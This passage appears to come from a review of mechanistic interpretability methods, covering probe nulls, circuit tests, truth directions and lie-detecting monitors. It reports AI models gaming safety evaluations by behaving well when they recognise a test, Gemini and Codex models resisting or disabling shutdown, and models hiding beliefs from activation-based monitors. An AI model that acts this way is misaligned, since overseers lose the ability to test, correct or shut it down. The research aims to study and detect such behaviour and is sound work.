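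The test is valid for any number of nulls, but a small number limits how strong the evidence can be. A researcher who probes all 12 layers of a model and corrects for the 12 attempts needs $p$ to be at most $0.05/12$, which takes at least 239 nulls even if the real network beats them all. The researcher should also report the size of the gap, because $p$ can be tiny even when the real network's advantage is small.

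What the test rules out depends on the null. A sensible way to choose one is to state the dullest rival account of the result, then build a network in which that account is true and the interesting claim is false, changing as little else as possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds, which suit different rivals:

- **Random weights throughout** test whether the result needs training at all.
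- **Random layers above trained embeddings** test whether the layers add anything to what the word lists already contain. Randomising a single block asks the same about that block.
- **A random rotation of the activations** tests claims that individual neurons are special. It is useless against a linear probe, which can simply rotate with the activations and score as well as before.
- **Shuffled labels** test whether the probe could have fitted any labelling. They hold the network fixed, so they can't show what it learned.
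- **An earlier training checkpoint**, from before the model could do the task, tests whether the explanation depends on the ability it is supposed to explain.

An explanation looks stronger than it is when the null is too easy to beat, and weaker than it is when the null retains some of the mechanism. The scrambled-label control in the experiment on expert cues may have had the second problem.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

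*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests. An ideal circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, removing it should destroy the model's ability to do the task, and it should contain only parts the task needs.

For the equivalence test, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's on a random input. The circuit passes unless the data show that it violates

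$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1$$

The circuit should outscore the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the score of what remains still varies with the full model's score. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the added connections. Removing a genuine connection should have a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals.

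Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from programs compiled directly into a transformer's weights, and these passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating sequences, found in a small transformer, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The name circuit and the Greater-Than circuit, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three.

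Those failures are less serious than they sound. The name circuit was more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so it is far from arbitrary. But it does contain parts it doesn't need, since removing about a fifth of its connections left its faithfulness roughly unchanged. The same was true of removing about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit.

The equivalence test also has a weakness, because it measures how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 3 logits on every sentence. A circuit that prefers it by 2.99 logits on every sentence never outscores the model, so it fails. A circuit that prefers the right name by 4 logits on half of the sentences, and the wrong name by 1 logit on the rest, outscores the model half the time, so it passes.

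All three tests also assume that the circuit is good unless there is enough evidence against it, so almost any circuit would pass if tested on only a handful of sentences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit. A stricter equivalence test would assume that the circuit differs from the model unless the data showed otherwise.

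They also got an odd result when they tested removal. When they replaced signals with values from an altered prompt, knocking out the entire model hurt performance on the name task less than knocking out the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

### Planted mechanisms

Ordinary networks have no known correct circuit to check an explanation against. *InterpBench* (2024) trains 86 small transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance, so that researchers can check whether a method finds the right parts. It argues that these small networks are an easy test, so a method that can't recover their circuits won't give faithful results in a large language model.

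A method's success on a planted network is much weaker evidence than its failure. A planted network runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once with shared parts. It may also lack the backups and opposing heads that GPT-2 small developed. More basically, its makers gave it a mechanism of the type the methods look for, so finding that mechanism can't show that ordinary training produces mechanisms of the same type.

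Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide a way to compare the two settings. Their benchmark includes one network with a planted circuit for the name task and four ordinary language models. For the planted circuit, the score measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others. For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of many sizes and measure how far each one's faithfulness $f$ is from 1, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's preference:

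$$\text{distance} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections. Averaging over circuit sizes prevents anyone from gaining an advantage by choosing a convenient size.

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | GPT-2 small (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
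| Fast estimate, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Fast estimate, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection did worse than chance on the planted circuit but had the best score on GPT-2 small. Anyone choosing a method by its results on the planted circuit would have rejected it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the columns measure different things, the slow method saw fewer examples, and the tests on GPT-2 small also used values from another input. But it does show that a method's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in the other. Using networks with known mechanisms doesn't solve the problem with faithfulness itself, because Geng and colleagues found misranking in planted networks as well.

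The benchmark's other track tests claims about what a model's internal values represent, such as the claim that a model carries the one when it adds. The test runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but replaces the supposed carry value with the one from 30 + 47, which doesn't. A model that carries should then answer 32 instead of 42. Using directions trained to isolate the carry, the swap produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% of the time in the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions, the figures were 84% and 88%. The evidence for carrying is therefore weak, but without knowing how the models add, we can't tell whether they don't carry or the search failed to find the carry.

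Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons in this track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a follow-up competition, reports substantial improvements from methods with non-linear components. I would want to see those methods run on untrained networks before counting this as progress, because Sutter and colleagues reached perfect scores on untrained networks with flexible maps.

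### Setting the pass mark in advance

Every test so far can become weaker evidence if the researcher decides what counts as passing after running it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from 2026, argues that claims about a network's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone uses them to evaluate or repair a model. For a claim that supports a repair, it asks for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. It argues that many current explanations do not meet these standards.

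Its example is a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron controls the choice of gender. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it may not be. Both explanations fit all the data. The claim of bias becomes falsifiable once the researcher predicts how the neuron will respond to a man who isn't a doctor, and agrees to drop the claim if the prediction fails.

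Some recent studies make such commitments numerical. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), for example, set its pass marks before analysing a small transformer. It argues that a claim that misses a fixed mark has failed in a specific way, and that researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim that passes. The study credits three of its most useful results to failures that the marks had made "sharp instead of negotiable".

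Preregistration also makes null results harder to hide. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which studies the automatic scoring of neuron labels, listed three possible outcomes before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400, and ruled out excluding any neurons afterwards. The tested method's results were significantly higher than the published GPT-4 results. For other tests run under preset rules, the study reports "not shown" and "not resolved". *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), on how different models represent the same things, lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. Readers can inspect most of its frozen plans, but ten files are still withheld.

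A prediction made in advance can still be a poor test of an explanation, as the coset account's successful prediction about absolute values was. Preregistration stops a researcher from changing the criterion for success after seeing the results, but a false explanation might still meet that criterion.

### Whether a classification improves judgement

No study has yet shown that people who use a classification like this one judge explanations better than people who don't. The nearest evidence is on how often papers omit the necessary checks. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and then had two people code 30, which also lacked sections on the assumptions behind causal claims. They propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy and assumptions that support it, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. This may be good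 advice, but the audits measured only what the papers left out, and some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

The language models that coded claims for Joshi and colleagues also often disagreed, which suggests that applying a scheme itself takes judgement. Researchers could try out the table of tests directly on planted networks by giving two groups the same mixture of true and false explanations, giving only one group the table, and seeing which group accepted fewer of the false ones.

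### One direction for truth

The claim that a language model represents the truth of statements along one direction in its activations is a good one to audit because researchers have tested it in many ways. Much of its support comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which found that simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", separated clearly in the activations of LLaMA-2 models. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. The paper also reported that the separating directions for different sets of statements aligned "often, but not always".

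A claim that a model has one truth direction can fail because several directions carry the same information. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe on many kinds of truth and lying together, removed its direction from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained another probe and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each classified every kind of statement well. After removing the general directions, they found others that worked almost only for a single kind of statement, such as fiction. These probe results show that truth can be read from several directions, but not that the model has several working mechanisms.

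Non-identifiability explains the best-known failure. In ordinary statements about cities, truth goes together with close association, because Paris and France are both associated and correctly paired. "The city of Paris is not in France" keeps the association but is false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark report. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to build a lie detector without this weakness. Their explanation was that truth occupies two dimensions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on ordinary statements mixes them, so its score is roughly

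$$t\,(g + s\,r)$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $s$ is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one, and $g$ and $r$ are the strengths of the general and reversing signals. If $g = 1$ and $r = 2$, a true ordinary statement scores 3 but a true negated one scores −1, and the probe calls it false.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. From layers 4 to 10, a probe that was nearly perfect on ordinary city statements ranked negated ones almost completely backwards. The general signal became stronger than the reversing one only in the middle layers. The two were about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation. From the middle layers on, a probe could still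 be detecting truth rather than the reversing signal. A researcher who had probed only one early layer, using only ordinary statements, could not have noticed the reversal.

A truth probe might also be detecting how probable the text is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark chose data that help separate the two. In LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's probability had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth for ordinary city statements and −0.63 for negated ones, so a probe that succeeds on both can't be relying on probability alone. It may still rely on other correlates of truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models answering in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The study, which Bürger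 also co-authored, calls for training data that separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it.

The evidence from interventions is mixed. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and patched in activations from the same sentence about Toronto. Patching at the end of the statement pushed the answer towards "TRUE". That patch carried over everything the activation held, including information about the city, but their more targeted changes to activations made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

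Ying and colleagues instead tested whether moving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations along truth directions made it favour correct answers to factual questions over wrong ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction had absorbed some variation due to flattery, which may explain why it lowered the odds. The two results can both be right if truth directions affect how a model labels a statement it is given but have little to do with how it produces facts.

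Tests of scope narrow the claim most. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the best direction in the early and middle layers almost perpendicular to the old one. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that its probes generalised well and that more capable models represented truth more consistently across negation.

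Lying is even harder to test for. A summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum reports 95% accuracy at detecting complex, realistic lies. But probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary truths did barely better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. Training on all the kinds of statement together restored good performance, so there is a direction that covers them all. Training on a narrower set doesn't find that direction, and a new kind of lie may still fall outside it.

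The last row concerns what the word "truth" adds, which is the claim that such a direction shows what a model believes. Lie detectors depend on a similar claim. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or on output probabilities got sharply worse on these models, and Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Ying and colleagues suggest that further training makes chat models flatter users by moving the direction for flattery away from those for other falsehoods. This explanation is also unconfirmed, because although the directions did move apart, nobody has moved them back to see whether the flattery stops.

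The strongest claim consistent with all six rows is roughly: "In the middle and later layers of the Llama and Gemma models tested, activations contain linear information about whether a short, simple factual statement is true. This information carries over between several topics and to simple negations, and in LLaMA-2 models, changing activations along directions found this way can change whether the model labels a statement true or false."

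## Whether an explanation must match the mechanism to be useful

A lie detector that reads a direction in a model's activations could work well even if the model never uses that direction. Similarly, a barometer doesn't cause storms, but a sailor can use it to predict them without knowing how they form. Calling a mismatch between explanation and mechanism a failure assumes that the two should match, and researchers disagree about that.

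### A computation to find

Realists hold that a trained network carries out a particular computation, which an explanation should identify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this view from the fact that networks generalise. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen can't have memorised the answers, so it must have learned regularities from its training data. Training builds those regularities into the network's internal structure, which produces its answers. On this view, an explanation is right or wrong about a structure that existed before anyone studied it.

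Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. The conjecture doesn't cover everything a network does, and they accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the practical case for realism. Researchers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes to a model might defeat it. Without that understanding, they would be like someone who repairs software by changing settings until it works and has no idea what will break it again.

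Even if there is one true computation, the evidence may not single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists need identifiability more than anyone, without arguing that they should give up their view. It also says that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, but that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, the network determines which explanation does best. Realists also lack an agreed target. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

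Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, but argues that weaker tests show progress. The name circuit's 26 heads have 64 channels each, whereas Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Those circuits come from models the team trained from scratch to have few connections, so they show that a network can have compact mechanisms, but not that ordinary networks do.

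### Success on a task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are measurable and stand in for a safety goal. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders sparser and more accurate, but its members say they learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were often poor.

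Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This let them discover, without identifying a circuit, that the tests had stopped working.

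However, the meaning of the 8% depends on the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues mention that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened, but say researchers should check for it.

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the goal. For instance, some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when someone rephrases the question. Nanda and colleagues similarly warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

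This reply is right, but it doesn't require realism. A researcher has to rule out only the rival explanations that predict different behaviour in the conditions that matter. Sometimes a simple experiment is enough. Nanda and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. They read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. Gemini then complied every time. The guess could have failed this test, and Nanda and colleagues also count such predictions as proxy tasks. But other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation for Gemini may not apply to other models.

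### Choosing among explanations that fit

When several explanations fit the evidence, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose choosing by "explanatory virtues", qualities that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most weight to simplicity, success on later observations, and being hard to vary. They score the last of these as

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

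where $P(x \mid E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observations $x$, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score.

Suppose an explanation takes 50 bits to state and gives the observations a probability of $2^{-10}$. Using logarithms to base 2, its score is −10 − 50 = −60. Adding an exception that takes 8 bits to state and raises the probability to $2^{-5}$ lowers the score to −63, so the exception isn't worth adding. If the exception took only 3 bits, the score would rise to −58, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary. Relabelling a "wedding neuron" as a "ceremonies neuron" after seeing it respond to some graduations is a small change of this kind.

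Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unity, the ability to explain several findings by the same means. They criticise work on circuits for treating each task separately, even when two tasks share components. The last of the three accounts of the permutation networks has this unity because it explains what both earlier groups observed.

The virtues have to favour true explanations of networks, and it isn't clear that they all do. One can measure simplicity by the number of parts, the length of the description or the shortest program that would produce it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field has yet to settle on a measure, and even an agreed one couldn't break the tie between two identical pathways. Success on later observations is the least disputed of the virtues because it means passing new tests. The others are more useful for deciding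 which explanation to test first.

### Doubts about compact mechanisms

Sceptics think that large networks may have no mechanism simple enough to find. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares them to the weather, which forecasters don't predict by tracking molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and the essay argues that if a paragraph could capture what they do, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any short account will also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

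The argument from size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but less against an explanation of one behaviour, since a huge network can still do one particular thing simply. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because Nanda and colleagues themselves describe networks as having some legible structure behind their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress.

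The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual components. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which used steering, is a success for this approach. But the approach still leaves open what the network uses, because a direction that changes behaviour when researchers steer with it may normally play no part in that behaviour. The essay also notes that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and takes this as evidence that individual components reveal little. But self-repair could produce that result even if the removed layers mattered.

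### Explanations built into the network

Another response is to train a network so that its explanation is part of the computation. A concept bottleneck does this by making the network pass its information through a layer of labelled concepts before it gives an answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built an 8-billion-parameter language model of this type, Steerling-8B, using more than 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible token $y$ splits exactly into three parts:

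$$\text{score}(y) = w_y \cdot c + w_y \cdot u + w_y \cdot r$$

where $c$ comes from the labelled concepts, $u$ from unlabelled concepts that the model developed for itself, $r$ is the remainder, and $w_y$ converts each part into a score for $y$.

Such constraints seem to weaken a model less than is often assumed. Madsen and colleagues found a small loss in performance that didn't grow as they increased training compute a thousandfold, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

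These results are stronger evidence about the method's drawbacks than about how well people can understand the model. One measure, the share of the output that comes from concepts, includes unlabelled concepts. If labelled concepts contributed 1 unit, unlabelled concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the model would score 90%, although people could read only a tenth of the total. The exact split also covers only the final step. Before that, a transformer computes which concepts are present, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every part of that process.

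A label can also be incomplete, a problem researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concept's calculated effect on the output would be correct, but the label would mislead readers. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce leakage by penalising the concept layer for keeping unnecessary information about the input. They report better accuracy and more reliable concept edits across six families of models.

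*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage makes a model less interpretable. It argues that the usual measures would rate a leaky model with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled values above a model that doesn't leak. This may reflect the limitations of the measures more than the model's interpretability, since the paper acknowledges that they may not detect whether a model reasons with the concepts as an expert would.

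### A monitor that reads a correlate

Suppose a monitor flags lies by reading a model's activations. It has worked in every test so far, but the signal it reads only correlates with lying, and the model doesn't use that signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports experiments close to this case.

A model's prompt gives it a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report the number truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the true number using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true number always matches the answer the model should give, so the training data doesn't determine which of the two a probe has learned to detect.

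In Llama-3.1-8B, two such probes, trained with different wordings of the system prompt, were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. Jayabahu then tested them on the same conversations with rivals in place of allies, using a score that is 1 if the probe ranks every 1 above every 0, and 0 if the ranking is fully reversed. One probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. Because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, the second probe would score 0.920 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

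In another experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it did so every time. Probes trained only on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 on average, while probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret number, so even the perfect probes may be reading a copy of it left over from the prompt that the model doesn't use.

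A pragmatist who had tested the two Llama probes only on conversations with allies would have had no reason to prefer either. A realist could object that neither probe had been shown to read what the model uses, but this wouldn't have identified the good probe either. Testing them on a conversation in which the truth and the prescribed answer differed did identify it, and Joshi and colleagues' reply calls for this kind of test. Building a "truth" concept into the network wouldn't remove the problem if the labels used to train it always agreed with the prescribed answer.

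Knowing what the model uses would still help us judge how long a monitor will keep working. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which probes' average score outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after further training that hadn't targeted the probes. A model can easily lose a correlate it doesn't need. A monitor that reads information the model needs in order to lie fails only once the model has another way to lie.

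### How much each use requires

The degree of match an explanation needs depends on what people want to do with it:

| Use | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | A correlation that holds wherever people rely on it |
| Steering behaviour | The group of dimensions that carries the concept |
| Editing one fact | The individual variable that carries the fact |
| Assuring safety | Every route that could produce the dangerous behaviour |

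A monitor used only for prediction can rely on a signal that correlates with the behaviour without causing it, but its users have to know where the correlation holds. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved detection by only 0.032 on a 0-to-1 scale, while choosing the best probe for each kind in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and choose probes to match.

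Controlling a model's behaviour requires more than predicting it, because changing something that only correlates with the behaviour doesn't change the behaviour. The rows on steering and editing follow the minimum requirements proposed by Joshi and colleagues. Steering can work if it moves the right group of dimensions, even if nobody knows what each one does. Editing a single fact requires finding the variable for that fact alone, since changing a variable that mixes several facts would alter the others too. It is still an open question which requirements are enough in practice.

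Safety assurance is the most demanding use of an explanation because it covers situations that nobody has tested. If researchers can test every possible input, as they can with the permutation networks, they don't need an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such exhaustive testing a brute-force proof, and note that a faithful explanation can make a shorter proof possible. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so researchers have to rely on an explanation for the untested inputs, and any errors in it may concern those inputs.

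Ayonrinde and Jaburi knew of no way to get informative proofs for much larger models. A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that people could ever answer questions about a model perfectly, because they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter once hoped for a looser kind of assurance, but says that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even that hard in practice.
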